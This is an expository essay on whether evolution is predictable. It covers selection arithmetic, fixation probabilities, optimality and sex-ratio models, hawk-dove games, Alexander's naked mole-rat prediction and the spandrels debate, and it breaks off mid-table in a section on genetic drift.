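# Contingency and Convergence in Evolution, and How Far Natural Selection Lets Us Predict

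## Selection, chance and history: the terms of the debate

Contingency is the dependence of an outcome on earlier events that could have gone otherwise, and convergence is the independent evolution of similar features in separate lineages. Biologists and philosophers have long disputed which of the two better describes the history of life. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould gave the dispute its best-known form in 1989, when he imagined replaying the tape of life from some early point and asked whether anything like the present living world would evolve again. The answer also matters for forecasts, because someone who argues from natural selection that a virus will become resistant to a drug, or that intelligence will appear on other planets, assumes that selection tends to produce the same result by more than one route.

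The two sides largely agree on how evolution works from one generation to the next, but they disagree about what these processes produce over thousands or millions of generations.

### The processes and their conditions

*Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) names four basic processes of evolution. Mutation creates new variants by altering the hereditary material. Recombination, as in sexual reproduction, puts existing variants together in new combinations. Natural selection is a systematic difference in how well types survive and reproduce, caused by how well they fit their environment. Genetic drift is change in the frequency of types caused by chance differences in survival and reproduction. Mutation and recombination supply the variety, while selection and drift determine which variants spread or disappear. All but selection are chance processes.

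A "chancy" event can still have a cause. A particular photon of ultraviolet light may cause a particular mutation, but nobody can know beforehand which photon will hit which stretch of DNA. The philosopher Pence separates four ideas that writers on evolution conflate when they use the word: a sequence without pattern, an event nobody can foresee, an event without a determining cause, and a causal process that produces its results with certain probabilities. A forecaster can work with unforeseeable events and probabilities without settling the metaphysics of causes.

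Drift is usually pictured as drawing coloured balls from an urn, an image that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* traces to the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky. A blindfolded person who draws many balls will get the colours in nearly the urn's proportions, but a small draw may differ considerably, and over repeated draws the proportions wander. Drift is therefore strongest in small populations. Selection is like looking at the balls and choosing them by colour. Philosophers still disagree about whether drift and selection are two processes or two aspects of one, a question Jeler takes up in *Two kinds of drift?*, but the arithmetic of changing frequencies is the same on either view.

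*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin 1970) gives three requirements for natural selection: individuals in a population differ (variation), the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and parents and offspring are alike in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). Fitness, here and in most of the literature, is the expected reproductive success of a type in a given environment, usually relative to a rival type. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance, so traits could be passed on through culture as well as genes. He did not require scarcity either. When two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the one that divides faster still makes up a growing share of the total.

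The heredity condition should require that offspring inherit the trait, rather than fitness itself. Lewontin himself put it that way in 1980. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, imagines a population in which tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and height is heritable, but in the next generation height makes no difference to reproduction. Selection has made the population taller even though fitness did not pass from parent to child.

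Godfrey-Smith reads such lists of conditions as recipes for change that work if other things are equal. Lewontin's original wording was already conditional, since he wrote that a population will evolve "while they hold". The conditions give a biologist reason to expect change, but predicting which variants will appear, which will prevail and how long that will take requires numbers.

### A 5% advantage

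Take a type whose fitness is 5% higher than its rival's, in an organism that reproduces without sex, and suppose it already makes up 1% of a very large population. Write $s$ for the advantage, so $s = 0.05$. In each generation the odds of the favoured type (its number divided by the rival's number) grow by the factor $1+s$. The selection notes in ICTS's *Population Genetics Course*, from the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in India, derive the result for $t$ generations:

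$$\text{odds}_t = \text{odds}_0 \times (1+s)^t$$

At 1% the odds are 1 to 99 and at 99% they are 99 to 1, so they have to grow 9,801-fold. That takes $\ln 9801 / \ln 1.05$ generations, or about 188, half of them to get from 1% to 50%. Because the time depends only on the logarithm of the odds, a type that starts at one in a million, ten thousand times rarer, takes only twice as long to reach 99%, about 377 generations.

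This looks like a very dependable process. But the calculation leaves out drift, and drift matters a great deal when the type is new. Suppose that the same 5% advantage belongs to a single mutant individual. In 1927 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane worked out its prospects, and the ICTS notes go through the steps. The mutant leaves 1.05 offspring on average, but the actual number varies from individual to individual; Haldane's calculation uses the Poisson distribution, which fits a case where reproductive luck is random. The probability of leaving no offspring at all is then $e^{-1.05}$, or 35%. So about a third of such mutants vanish at once, and the descendants of the others face similar risks in their turn. Let $E$ be the probability that the whole line eventually dies out. A mutant with $i$ offspring leaves no lasting descendants if all $i$ lines die out, which has probability $E^i$. Averaging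 over the possible values of $i$ gives

$$E = e^{-(1-E)(1+s)}$$

and for small $s$ the solution is a survival probability, $1-E$, of about $2s$. With a 5% advantage that is 10% (solving the equation exactly gives 9.4%). About nine in ten of these mutants, each of them better than its rivals, leave no lasting trace. Strictly, as the blog post *couple of notes on fixation prob. of beneficial allele* (2013) points out, $2s$ is the probability that the mutation never disappears from an infinite population, since in an infinite population it cannot take over completely in any finite time.

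*On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population* (Kimura, 1962) gave a more general formula that also covers finite populations and harmful mutations. In a population of ten breeding organisms with two copies of each gene, a new mutation with no effect on fitness has a 5% chance of spreading to the whole population, and one that lowers fitness by 5% per copy still has a chance of about 1.6%. In a population of a thousand, the harmful mutation's chance is practically zero.

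A mutation with the same advantage is therefore unlikely to spread from a few copies but almost certain to spread from many, so chance matters mostly while the mutation is rare. If fifty individuals carry it, the probability that all fifty lines die out is below 1%. In a population of 100,000, a type at 1% has a thousand carriers, and its risk of loss by drift is negligible. Kimura also observed that once enough individuals carry an advantageous mutation, selection will almost certainly spread it through the rest of the population.

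Even the figure of 188 generations assumes that the advantage keeps the same sign and size throughout. If the environment changes after 94 generations, when the two types are equally common, and the rival gains the 5% edge, the first type will be back at 1% after another 94 generations. A change in size alone has a smaller effect, but it still alters the timing. The climb takes 234 generations if the true advantage is 4%, and 158 if it is 6%. An error of one percentage point in measuring fitness is easy to make in the field. Nosil, Flaxman and colleagues (2020), in *Increasing our ability to predict contemporary evolution*, argue that poor data on selection can limit prediction, apart from any randomness in evolution itself. More data can reduce this problem, but no amount will let us predict which mutation comes next.

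Kimura also studied an advantage that fluctuates at random from generation to generation. In his example, the average advantage is a tenth of the variance, and the type starts at 1% of a very large population. Its chance of taking over is only about 3%, whereas a steady advantage would make success almost certain. The fluctuations in this example are extreme, since an average advantage of 1% would go with a standard deviation of about 32 percentage points. Still, it shows that a type that is fitter on average can fail to take over, even where ordinary drift is negligible.

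The condition applies in a real case that LibreTexts' *One-Locus Models of Selection* uses as a teaching example. A macaque was infected with an engineered monkey virus that carried a gene from HIV, and twelve weeks later it received a drug aimed at the product of that gene. A resistance mutation went from undetectable in week 13 to present in the entire virus population by week 20. Anyone who knew the size of the mutation's advantage could have forecast most of that rise. But the advantage depended on the drug, and the theory of natural selection cannot predict whether a monkey will be given one.

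### Landscapes and histories

The arithmetic is easy with two competing types, but even a simple organism has too many possible genotypes to list. In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the adaptive landscape to picture this larger problem. Dietrich and Skipper describe it as one of the most famous metaphors in biology. The landscape maps genotypes or traits to fitness, which is shown as height, and places similar genotypes close together. Selection tends to push a population uphill, while mutation and drift scatter it.

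If the landscape has a single peak, a population will reach it from any starting point, given enough time and a steady environment. A biologist who knows the environment then needs to know very little history to predict the outcome. If there are several peaks, a population climbs the slope it is on and may stop at a low peak, because every small step from there leads down. Which peak it reaches depends on where it began and which mutations came first. A landscape has several peaks only where there is epistasis, which means that a mutation's effect depends on which other mutations are present.

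The map has well-known faults. It has only two dimensions, while the space of genotypes has an enormous number, so intuitions about hills and valleys may mislead. Blount and colleagues add that the usual picture ignores how organisms develop, and that a change of environment can move the peaks or turn a hill into a valley. But the map makes it easy to see that even if selection is perfectly reliable at every step, the final result can still depend on accidents. Showing that selection is powerful is therefore not enough to refute the case for contingency.

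The term "contingency" has caused confusion, partly because Gould never formally defined it. Blount and colleagues find two meanings in the literature. In one, identical populations in identical conditions may still end up different. In the other, an outcome depends causally on its particular history, so a different past would have produced a different result. The philosopher John Beatty covers both meanings by describing a contingent outcome as one that depends on a history that did not have to happen. The two meanings still call for different experiments. To test the first, researchers start several copies of one population and see whether they diverge. To test the second, they put populations with different pasts in the same environment and see whether the differences persist.

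Biologists use "convergence" in a narrow sense and a broad one. Some reserve the word for distant relatives and speak of "parallel evolution" when close relatives independently evolve the same trait. Blount and colleagues consider this distinction too unclear and call every independently evolved similarity convergence. The broad usage is convenient, but it groups together cases that differ greatly in their value as evidence. Two sister species that evolve the same trait share most of their genes and developmental processes, so their similarity is weaker evidence of what selection would do from a different starting point.

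Whether evolution has repeated itself also depends on how closely we compare the results. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, both feed on grubs that they dig out of dead wood, the woodpecker with its beak and the aye-aye with a long thin finger. Evolution has repeated itself in their way of life but not in their anatomy, because birds and primates had different body parts to modify.

### How predictions differ

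Much of the disagreement about whether evolution is predictable comes from people having different predictions in mind. *Towards evolutionary predictions* (Wortel, Agashe and colleagues, 2022) draws a comparison with weather forecasting, where "will it rain tomorrow?" and "how much rain will fall?" are separate questions. Evolutionary predictions can differ in at least four ways that matter to the dispute.

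One is the time horizon. According to Wortel and colleagues, forecasts of which influenza strains will be common are useful for no more than about a year. The limit differs between systems, and accurate short-term forecasts are weak evidence that long-term forecasts will be accurate.

The level of detail also matters. Predicting that bacteria will evolve to use a new food is much less specific than predicting that they will do so through a given series of mutations. Blount and colleagues report that repeated experiments tend to give the most similar results for overall fitness, less similar results for the traits behind it and the least similar for the genetic changes. Wortel and colleagues describe what they call an exceptional case, a study of 20 people with HIV who took a single drug, 3TC. In 19 of them the virus became resistant within three months through exactly the same mutation, so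 the gene, the trait and the timing were all predictable. Less specific predictions are easier to meet, but we learn nothing from one that would fit any result.

Predictions can also be conditional or unconditional. "If doctors treat these bacteria with an antibiotic, and some of the bacteria carry or acquire heritable resistance, then resistance will spread" is conditional, and biologists have excellent grounds for it. "Resistance will be common in this hospital in ten years" is unconditional. Justifying it requires the same biology plus a forecast of what doctors will prescribe, what other drugs will come into use and which mutations will occur. An argument from natural selection supports the conditional prediction directly, but it supports the unconditional one only to the extent that there is reason to expect the conditions to hold. This is easy to forget when they have held for a long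 time.

Finally, a prediction may concern one lineage or life in general. Predicting that some animal somewhere will walk on land is usually far safer than predicting that the descendants of a particular fish will. A single mutant with the 5% advantage from the earlier example has roughly one chance in ten of founding a lasting line. If the same mutation arises thirty separate times in a large population, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95%, although nobody can say which. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. Thirty lineages that inherited the same body plan, or that live through the same catastrophe, may succeed or fail together, in which case the chance that at least one succeeds is much lower.

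## Predictions from models of optimal design, 1930 to 1978

Biologists can sometimes predict a trait without knowing which mutations produced it or in what order. They assume that selection has had enough time and heritable variation to work on, then ask which of the available options would leave the most descendants. Between 1930 and 1978, this method, a working form of adaptationism, had some of its best results in the study of sex ratios, fights and mating.

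### The recipe

An optimality model starts with a list of options, such as how long an animal might spend on a task. It also includes a measure of fitness, in practice usually a stand-in such as eggs fertilised per hour, and constraints that fix how much each option yields. The modeller calculates the best option and compares it with what the animals do. If an option's payoff depends on how many other animals choose it, there may be no single best choice, and the modeller looks instead for an option, or a stable mix of options, that no alternative can displace.

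Geoff Parker's work on yellow dung flies in the 1970s is a simple example. Males wait around fresh cow droppings, where females come to lay. Most of the females have mated before, but the last male to copulate with a female fertilises most of the eggs she then lays. The longer he copulates, the more of them he fertilises, with diminishing returns, and all the while he is missing other females. So the options are copulation times $t$, and the measure of fitness is eggs fertilised per minute. The constraints are the curve $g(t)$, which gives the share of eggs fertilised after $t$ minutes, and the time $T$ that a male spends finding each female and guarding her while she lays, about 156 minutes. The male does best by maximising $g(t)/(T+t)$, which happens when

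$$g'(t) = \frac{g(t)}{T+t}$$

In words, he should stop when another minute of copulation adds no more than his average minute over the whole cycle.

Parker calculated that the best copulation time was 41 minutes, and the average in the field was about 36. The agreement is respectable, because the calculation did not use the observed times, but it is a less demanding test than it looks. If fertilisation approaches its ceiling exponentially, at the rate that makes 41 minutes the best time, a male who stops at 36 loses only about half a percent of his success. Selection can still act on a difference that small in a large population, so the gap may mean that the model left something out. For instance, the best time also depends on how many of the arriving females are virgins and whether males can tell.

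*On the copulation duration of the yellow dung fly* presents a later model that adds the male's sperm reserves and the time of day, and assumes that males optimise over a whole day. The model predicts longer copulations for larger and better-fed males. Both models assume that the fly does the best it can within its constraints, but they assume different constraints. A mismatch with the data is therefore evidence first against the constraints assumed, and only indirectly against the idea that selection has shaped the behaviour.

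### Fisher's equal sex ratio

In 1930 the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher explained why most species produce males and females in about equal numbers. The biologist Hamilton (1967) set out the argument in steps in *Extraordinary Sex Ratios*. Every child has one father and one mother, so the males of a generation have as many children in total as the females. If male births are rarer than female births, the average male therefore has more children than the average female. Parents with a hereditary tendency to produce sons will then have more grandchildren than other parents. The tendency spreads and males become more common, until the advantage disappears at a ratio of 1:1. The same reasoning applies when females are the rarer sex.

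In symbols, if males are a fraction $m$ of the generation, a mother who produces a fraction $x$ of sons can expect grandchildren in proportion to

$$\frac{x}{m} + \frac{1-x}{1-m}$$

At $m = 0.4$ a son is worth one and a half times as much as a daughter. At $m = 0.5$ the expression equals 2 whatever $x$ is, so a mother of ten sons does as well as a mother of ten daughters. Fisher's argument therefore predicts the sex ratio in the population but not the ratio in each family. More exactly, it predicts that the population will put equal total resources into raising each sex. If a son takes twice the resources to raise that a daughter does, there should be half as many sons as daughters.

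The argument holds even if a few males do most of the mating. Hamilton cites bark beetles in which half the offspring are male, although a successful male mates with several females, up to eight, and many other males die without mating.

The 1:1 ratio is weak evidence for the method, though. Everyone already knew about it, and in mammals and birds the separation of the sex chromosomes would give roughly equal numbers anyway. A better test needs a species for which the same reasoning predicts a different ratio, and whose mothers can produce it.

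### Hamilton's mothers on a patch

Hamilton found such species among small parasitic wasps. In many of these wasps, a few females lay their eggs on one isolated host, the offspring mate with each other there, and only the mated daughters leave. A mother's sons therefore compete for mates largely with their own brothers, not with the whole population as Fisher had assumed. Wasp mothers can also control the sex of each egg, because fertilised eggs become daughters and unfertilised eggs become sons (a system called haplodiploidy).

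Lehtonen, Malabusini and colleagues (2023), in *Individual- and group-level sex ratios under local mate competition*, give a short derivation of Hamilton's result. Let $n$ mothers share a patch and lay equal numbers of eggs. All of them produce a fraction $y$ of sons except one rare mutant, who produces $x$. Her fitness is

$$w = (1-x) + \frac{x}{x+(n-1)y}\,\big[(1-x)+(n-1)(1-y)\big]$$

The first term counts her daughters. The second is her sons' share of the matings, multiplied by the number of daughters on the patch. To find the ratio at which no small change pays, differentiate with respect to $x$, set $x = y$, and put the result equal to zero:

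$$-1-\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(n-1)(1-y)}{ny}=0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad y=\frac{n-1}{2n}$$

With two mothers the predicted share of sons is 25%, and with ten it is 45%. The share approaches Fisher's 50% as the number of mothers grows. With a single mother the formula gives zero, which Hamilton interpreted as just enough sons to fertilise all her daughters.

The formula needs a correction for haplodiploid species, where inbreeding makes mothers more closely related to their daughters but not to their sons. For two mothers, the corrected proportion of males is 3/14, or 21.4%. Hamilton's computer simulation had already given a value between 20.5% and 21.5%, though he did not understand why it was below 25%.

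### How well the wasps fit

The experimental evidence in 1967 was rough. In the wasp *Nasonia vitripennis*, the share of sons rose from 20% to 59% when a female had other females around her and met a host that others had already used. Hamilton's simplest model of two successive mothers predicted at most 25%, and he claimed only that the change was in the predicted direction.

Fig wasps later provided much more data. A few females crawl into a fig, pollinate it and lay their eggs. In many species they die inside, so researchers can count the mothers by counting the bodies. Frank (1985), in *Hierarchical selection theory and sex ratios. II. On applying the theory*, found strong support for the qualitative prediction, but the share of males was consistently lower than the models required. Greeff and Kjellberg (2022), in *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems*,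 found a similar pattern in 36 data sets on 25 species. The share of sons fell in only two of 33 data sets when there was a second mother, and in one of 25 when there was a third. But the average share of sons was 1.5 percentage points below the prediction with two mothers and 4.3 points below with three. Lone mothers produced about 12% sons. No current model makes a firm prediction for them, because nobody knows exactly how many males it takes to mate with every female and chew an exit from the fig.

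One likely reason the direction fits better than the numbers is that selection acts strongly against large errors in the sex ratio but only weakly against small ones. Greeff and Kjellberg calculate that in a population producing equal numbers of sons and daughters, a lone mother who cuts her sons to 10% gains 80% in fitness. A mother who shares a fig with one other and lays 210 eggs should have 45 sons, but any number from 42 to 48 gives her at least 99.9% of the best possible fitness. Clutch size also varies from fig to fig, which shifts the best number by a few sons.

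It is also unclear how much the wasps adjust their sex ratios in response to other mothers. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2015), in *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps*, killed mothers of five species with ether after an hour of laying. About two thirds of the eggs laid by then were male, compared with 14% to 21% over a mother's whole life. If a female lays her sons first and runs out of room because of crowding, she will produce a higher share of sons without responding to the other mothers. This cannot fully explain the pattern, because Greeff and Kjellberg list 13 species in which each mother produces a greater number of sons, not just a higher share, when other mothers are present. Even where crowding is the full explanation, laying sons first may be a product of selection. But it would then be a rule of thumb that roughly matches Hamilton's formula,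 and there would be no reason to expect a close fit in unusual conditions.

The biologist Steven Orzack objected that most studies compare the formula with averages, whereas the model assumes that every mother follows the best strategy. The average can be close to the optimum even when individual mothers are far from it. *Genomics of sex allocation in the parasitoid wasp Nasonia vitripennis* (Pannebakker, Cook and colleagues, 2020) compared 25 inbred lines and attributed about 11% of the variation in sex ratio to genetic differences. So selection has not eliminated all but the best genotype, at least in that laboratory stock.

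In some wasps, the proportion of sons hardly rises with the number of mothers, contrary to the prediction. *Cooperative interactions among females can lead to even more extraordinary sex ratios* reports that females of several *Melittobia* species produce about 2% sons when alone and hardly more in company, whereas the corrected formula gives 41% for seven mothers. Lehtonen and colleagues regard this puzzle as solved, because the females behave as if their companions were close relatives, which favours an extreme bias towards daughters. For *Sclerodermus*, another genus with few males whatever the number of mothers, they propose that dominant females kill other females' sons. Both explanations came after the original prediction failed. Each can be tested, although repairing a model in this way invites the charge that it cannot fail. Nobody has yet seen *Sclerodermus* females single out sons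 for killing, though they do sometimes eat eggs and young.

### Hawks, Doves and the good of the population

Hamilton compared the mothers on a patch to players in a game, since the success of each depends on what the others do. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price generalized this idea as the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), a strategy that no rare alternative can displace by spreading once nearly everyone follows it. Any alternative either does worse than the common strategy against opponents who follow the common strategy, or does equally well against them but worse against opponents who follow the alternative.

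The standard illustration is a contest over a resource that adds $V$ to the winner's fitness. A Hawk fights until it wins or is injured, and injury costs $C$. A Dove displays but retreats if the opponent attacks. Two Hawks are equally likely to win, and two Doves share the resource or win it half the time. The average payoffs to the player on the left are:

| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
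| Hawk | $(V-C)/2$ | $V$ |
| Dove | $0$ | $V/2$ |

If $V$ exceeds $C$, Hawk is always the better choice and everyone ends up fighting. If $C$ exceeds $V$, neither type can take over. A lone Hawk among Doves wins every contest, and a lone Dove among Hawks gets nothing, which beats the Hawks' average loss. Let $p$ be the share of Hawks. The two types do equally well when

$$p\,\frac{V-C}{2} + (1-p)V = (1-p)\frac{V}{2}$$

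which gives $p = V/C$. With $V = 4$ and $C = 10$, 40% of the population should be Hawks. Above that share Doves do better and increase, and below it Hawks do, so the mix is stable.

The population does worse at the stable mix than it would if all its members were Doves. The average payoff per contest is $V/2 - p^2C/2$, which is highest when there are no Hawks. In the example, it is 2 among Doves and 1.2 at the stable mix. But a population of Doves would not last, because the first Hawk to appear would earn 4.

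The wasps are a real biological case with the same result. Hamilton calculated that two mothers on a host have a combined fitness of 4 if both produce almost no sons, 3 if sons make up a quarter of each mother's offspring, and 2 if they make up half. Producing almost no sons is best for the pair, but if one mother does so while the other produces a quarter sons, the other has a fitness of 2.5 and she has only 1. The stable outcome is a quarter sons each, and its combined fitness of 3 is halfway between the best for the pair (4) and the result of all-out competition (2).

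Selection can even destroy a population. Hamilton considered a mutant Y chromosome whose sperm always reach the egg first, so its carriers have only sons. The mutant spreads because a Y chromosome passes only from father to son. In his simulation, it began in one male in a thousand, each female had two offspring, and by the fifteenth generation the expected number of females was below one. Fisher's equal sex ratio thus depends on which genes control the sex of the offspring.

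Such games are hard to test in nature, partly because $V$ and $C$ are hard to measure. *Dung Fly Struggles* applies a related model, the war of attrition, in which the contestant prepared to persist longer wins, to males fighting over a female. The observed times seemed to match the predicted distribution, but not when the data were separated by category of struggle. A good overall fit can come from combining several processes that do not fit individually.

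### Alexander's imaginary rodent

These predictions all concern a quantity in a known animal. In the mid-1970s the entomologist Richard Alexander more ambitiously described a hypothetical mammal that would live like ants or termites (Braude 1997, *The Predictive Power of Evolutionary Biology and the Discovery of Eusociality*). Eusocial animals live in colonies where a queen breeds and sterile workers help, and biologists then knew of none outside the insects. Hamilton had explained the many eusocial ants, bees and wasps by their haplodiploidy, which makes a female more closely related to her sisters than to her own young. Alexander put more weight on parental care and on parents' chance to manipulate their offspring into worker roles in a protected nest (Gadagkar 2021, *More Fun Than Fun: The Unlikely Stardom of the Naked Mole Rat*). Critics asked why, then, no bird or mammal had become eusocial,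 since parental care is common in both. Alexander responded by working out what such an animal would be like.

He reasoned from primitive termites, which live inside logs. Their nest is safe and expandable, with plenty of food close by that they can reach at little risk. Few logs could hold a colony of vertebrates, so the animal would live entirely underground, which suggested a mammal, and in particular a rodent. It would eat large roots and tubers, because small scattered items favour animals that forage alone. Such tubers are typical of tropical regions with a dry season. The soil would be hard clay, which keeps out digging predators, and the main enemy would be something like a snake, able to enter the burrow but vulnerable to attack by one or a few defenders. He therefore expected the animal to live in the open woodland or scrub of Africa.

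Alexander presented the idea in guest lectures at seven American universities in 1975 and 1976. At the lecture in Flagstaff, Arizona, the mammalogist Terry Vaughan told him it was a "perfect description" of the naked mole-rat, a burrowing rodent of East Africa, and referred him to Jennifer Jarvis, who had studied its ecology and physiology. Later work by Jarvis and others established that naked mole-rats are eusocial, and Braude judged that it also showed the rest of the description to be accurate.

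Only part of Alexander's list predicted something that nobody knew. Zoologists had known the species since the nineteenth century, and Vaughan could recognise it because specialists already knew its burrows and habitat. By Braude's account, Alexander did not know about those features and inferred them correctly. Nobody knew the colony's social system, so his claim that it had a queen and workers was a real prediction. However, Braude wrote about twenty years after the lectures and quotes no notes or recordings from them, so the exact wording of the twelve points before Vaughan spoke is known only from later testimony.

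The forecast was also conditional, describing where a eusocial vertebrate would live if one existed without predicting that every rodent in such a place would become eusocial. One success cannot show how often the conditions produce eusociality, or whether they are all necessary. The Damaraland mole-rat, which many zoologists also class as eusocial, lives in Kalahari sand rather than hard clay.

### What the models take as given

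Hamilton's formula takes the number of mothers, mating on the patch and control over each egg's sex as inputs, so it does not predict that wasps will have them. He thought haplodiploidy might have evolved along with this way of life in several lineages, but he did not rule out that it came first and made this way of life possible. He also noticed that males in these species often have no wings, as expected if they never leave the patch. But in three of the species he listed, only the males had wings, and he could offer no simple explanation for this.

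The models also assume that the genes can produce the best option. Hamilton tested this for pairs of mothers, with one gene in two versions and therefore three types of female. When the three types produced 40%, 25% and 10% sons, the population settled at 17.5%. When they produced 30%, 20% and 10%, it could settle at 26.7%, but there was also an unstable balance point, so the outcome depended on how common each version of the gene was at the start. Neither figure matches the 21% sons that no rival ratio can beat, although both ranges include it. When mating took place across the whole population, the ratio reached 50% as long as the range of types included it.

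That difference helps explain where the method succeeds. If a trait has a single stable equilibrium that selection reaches from any starting point, the modeller can ignore the trait's history. Sex ratios and copulation times are good candidates because they vary in small steps and many generations have faced the same problem. The calculation gives the equilibrium, but not the route to it or the time needed to reach it.

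A new kind of organism is harder to predict because the modeller has to list the options first. Before wasps evolved, nobody could have listed their sex ratios among the options. Alexander came closest to predicting a new kind of organism, but he could draw on termites and on living rodents, snakes and tubers, and the animal already existed. His reasoning could not show when a lineage of burrowing rodents would produce its first workers, or whether any lineage would.

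## The critique of adaptationism and the tests that followed, 1979 to 2009

The reasoning that worked for sex ratios and copulation times can also produce an explanation for almost any feature of any organism, whether or not selection shaped it. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Gould and Lewontin (1979) accused evolutionary biologists of accepting such explanations too easily, a habit they called the adaptationist programme. Like Darwin, they regarded selection as the most important mechanism of evolution. Gould later wrote in *The Pattern of Life's History* that their target was the idea that selection is responsible for everything in the form of organisms. The criticism matters for prediction because a forecaster who credits selection with too much will expect the wrong features to evolve again.

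### Spaces under a dome

A dome resting on four round arches leaves a tapering triangular space between each pair of neighbouring arches. Gould and Lewontin called these spaces spandrels, though Steadman, in *The spandrels of San Marco or rather the pendentives*, prefers the term pendentives. In St Mark's in Venice, each space holds a mosaic of an evangelist above a man pouring water from a pitcher. The spaces came with the dome and arches, and the mosaicists used them, but the design fits so well that a visitor might suppose the architect had made the spaces for the pictures. Gould and Lewontin compared biologists who make this kind of mistake to Voltaire's Dr Pangloss, who believed that noses exist to carry spectacles.

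The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that the builders did have a choice. Something has to fill the gap between a square of arches and a round dome, but its shape can vary. The builders could have used small arches across the corners, for example, and pendentives may have appealed to them as a surface for mosaics. Whether a feature is a by-product or a solution therefore depends on which alternatives were available, and researchers have to make an assumption about those alternatives before they can calculate an optimum.

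Gould and Lewontin argued that biologists first go wrong when they divide an organism into traits and explain each as the best design for some function. The human chin, for example, forms where two growth fields of the lower jaw meet, so selection may never have favored chins themselves. When a trait is less than optimal, they said, these biologists call it a compromise with other traits, and so treat even imperfection as evidence of good design. Mayr (1983), in *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?*, accepted much of this but doubted that the average evolutionist thought this way. He added that the chin is still an indirect product of selection, because selection influences both growth fields.

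### One story after another

A more serious charge was that biologists never rejected adaptive explanations. The biologist David Barash had placed a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs of mountain bluebirds while the resident male was away, once before the female laid and twice afterwards. The first time, the returning male was aggressive towards the dummy and, to a lesser degree, towards his mate. After that, he took less and less notice of the dummy and almost never threatened his mate. Barash concluded that males guard against adultery for as long as another male could still father their mate's young. But each male had seen the same dummy three times and might have learned that it was harmless. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that an obvious test would be to show a male the dummy for the first time after his mate had laid.

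When Morton and colleagues repeated the experiment with eastern bluebirds, no male attacked his mate at any stage. They conjectured that replacement females are scarcer in that species, so a male that drove his mate away would have trouble finding another, and they presumed that any careful study would agree with evolutionary theory. Gould and Lewontin asked what good a theory is if it cannot fail in careful study. An account that fits aggression in one species and equally fits its absence in the other would have predicted neither. Someone could have tested the conjecture about scarce females by counting the unmated birds, but without such a test it only protected the theory from a conflicting result.

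Mayr saw nothing wrong with trying a second adaptive hypothesis after the first had failed. Researchers on bird navigation had considered the sun, the stars, magnetism and smell in turn, and nobody thought this unscientific. He also argued that asking "what is it for?" had often led to discoveries. The physician William Harvey asked why veins have valves, and this helped him discover the circulation of the blood.

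Harvey, however, asked what valves do now. Gould and Lewontin objected to inferring why a feature arose from its present use. A label at Boston's Museum of Science suggested that *Tyrannosaurus* may have used its tiny front legs to get up. Perhaps it did, but its ancestors had longer front legs, so this use does not explain why the legs shrank. They may have shrunk as a side effect of growth changes that enlarged the head and hind legs. Biologists can test that idea by comparing the proportions of related animals.

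Mayr's better evidence came from fleas. Robert Traub had found that unrelated fleas living on the same kind of mammal or bird often evolve similar bristles, so reliably that a specialist can look at a new flea and correctly describe some features of its host. Every new species of flea could prove this wrong. Adaptive hypotheses do sometimes fail. Gould and Lewontin retell a story in which the philosopher Herbert Spencer claimed that the ridges of fingerprints protect the openings of the sweat glands, which he placed in the valleys between them. Francis Galton had examined fingers and replied that the glands open along the crests of the ridges.

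### By-products and constraints

Gould and Lewontin listed several ways in which features can arise without direct selection for them. For example, in some mites, flies and beetles that feed on short-lived fungi, females reproduce while still larvae. Selection apparently favoured rapid reproduction, and the mother's juvenile body is a side effect. Mayr answered that such explanations are themselves selectionist, and so belong to the adaptationist programme properly understood. He was right about this case, but a biologist could not predict the juvenile body from the advantage of breeding early without also knowing how these animals develop.

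Another example is a pattern of diverging lines, which may appear as ribs, colours or grooves, that recurs in molluscs and in the unrelated brachiopods. The palaeontologist Adolf Seilacher argued that it is usually useless, since many of the clams with coloured patterns live buried or have an opaque outer layer that hides the colours. The pattern probably comes from the way the shell-forming tissue grows. In one flattened clam, *Corculum cardissa*, though, the lines have become translucent windows over algae that live inside the shell. A feature can therefore evolve repeatedly without selection having favoured it each time.

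Even when selection clearly shaped a feature, there may have been several ways to produce it. Populations of the land snail *Cerion* on windy, rocky coasts in the West Indies almost always have white, thick, squat shells. They have at least two ways of growing white, two of growing thick and three of growing squat, and all 12 combinations occur in the Bahamas. A biologist could safely predict white, thick, squat shells on a newly surveyed coast of this type, but would need to know the population's history to predict which combination produced them. Gould and Lewontin doubted that it made sense to ask which combination was best.

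Adaptationists usually reply that constraints are temporary. If one gene has a good effect and a bad one, a later mutation may suppress the bad effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* cites work by Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman that supports part of this defence. Selection among a fixed set of genotypes may fail to reach the best form, but a population may get there over a long series of new mutations if the right ones appear and the environment stays stable enough in the meantime. How often both conditions hold in nature is an empirical question, and we can't tell from the argument when a constraint will disappear.

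Parker and Maynard Smith defended optimality models on different grounds in 1990. In their view, such a model assumes optimality in order to test the biologist's understanding of the constraints, such as the dung fly's sperm reserves, and does not test whether animals are optimal. This is a fair account of how many researchers work, but researchers who assume optimality cannot then cite the model's success as proof that selection optimises.

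### When drift overrides selection

Gould and Lewontin complained that biologists acknowledged genetic drift in principle and then ignored it. As a rule of thumb, drift dominates when the selection coefficient $s$, here the difference in fitness that one copy of a mutation makes, is well below $1/(2N)$. $N$ is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population that would drift as much as the real one, and is usually smaller than the actual number of individuals. A new neutral mutation also has a $1/(2N)$ chance of spreading to the whole population, because it is one of $2N$ copies of the gene with equal prospects, and selection matters to the extent that it changes that chance.

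Gould and Lewontin noted that when many genes influence a trait, selection on each of them is weak. Suppose that a trait makes a difference of 1% to fitness and depends equally on a thousand genes. Each gene then accounts for about 0.001%, or $s = 0.00001$. Kimura's formula gives these chances that a single new mutation will take over:

| | Population of 1,000 | Population of 1,000,000 |
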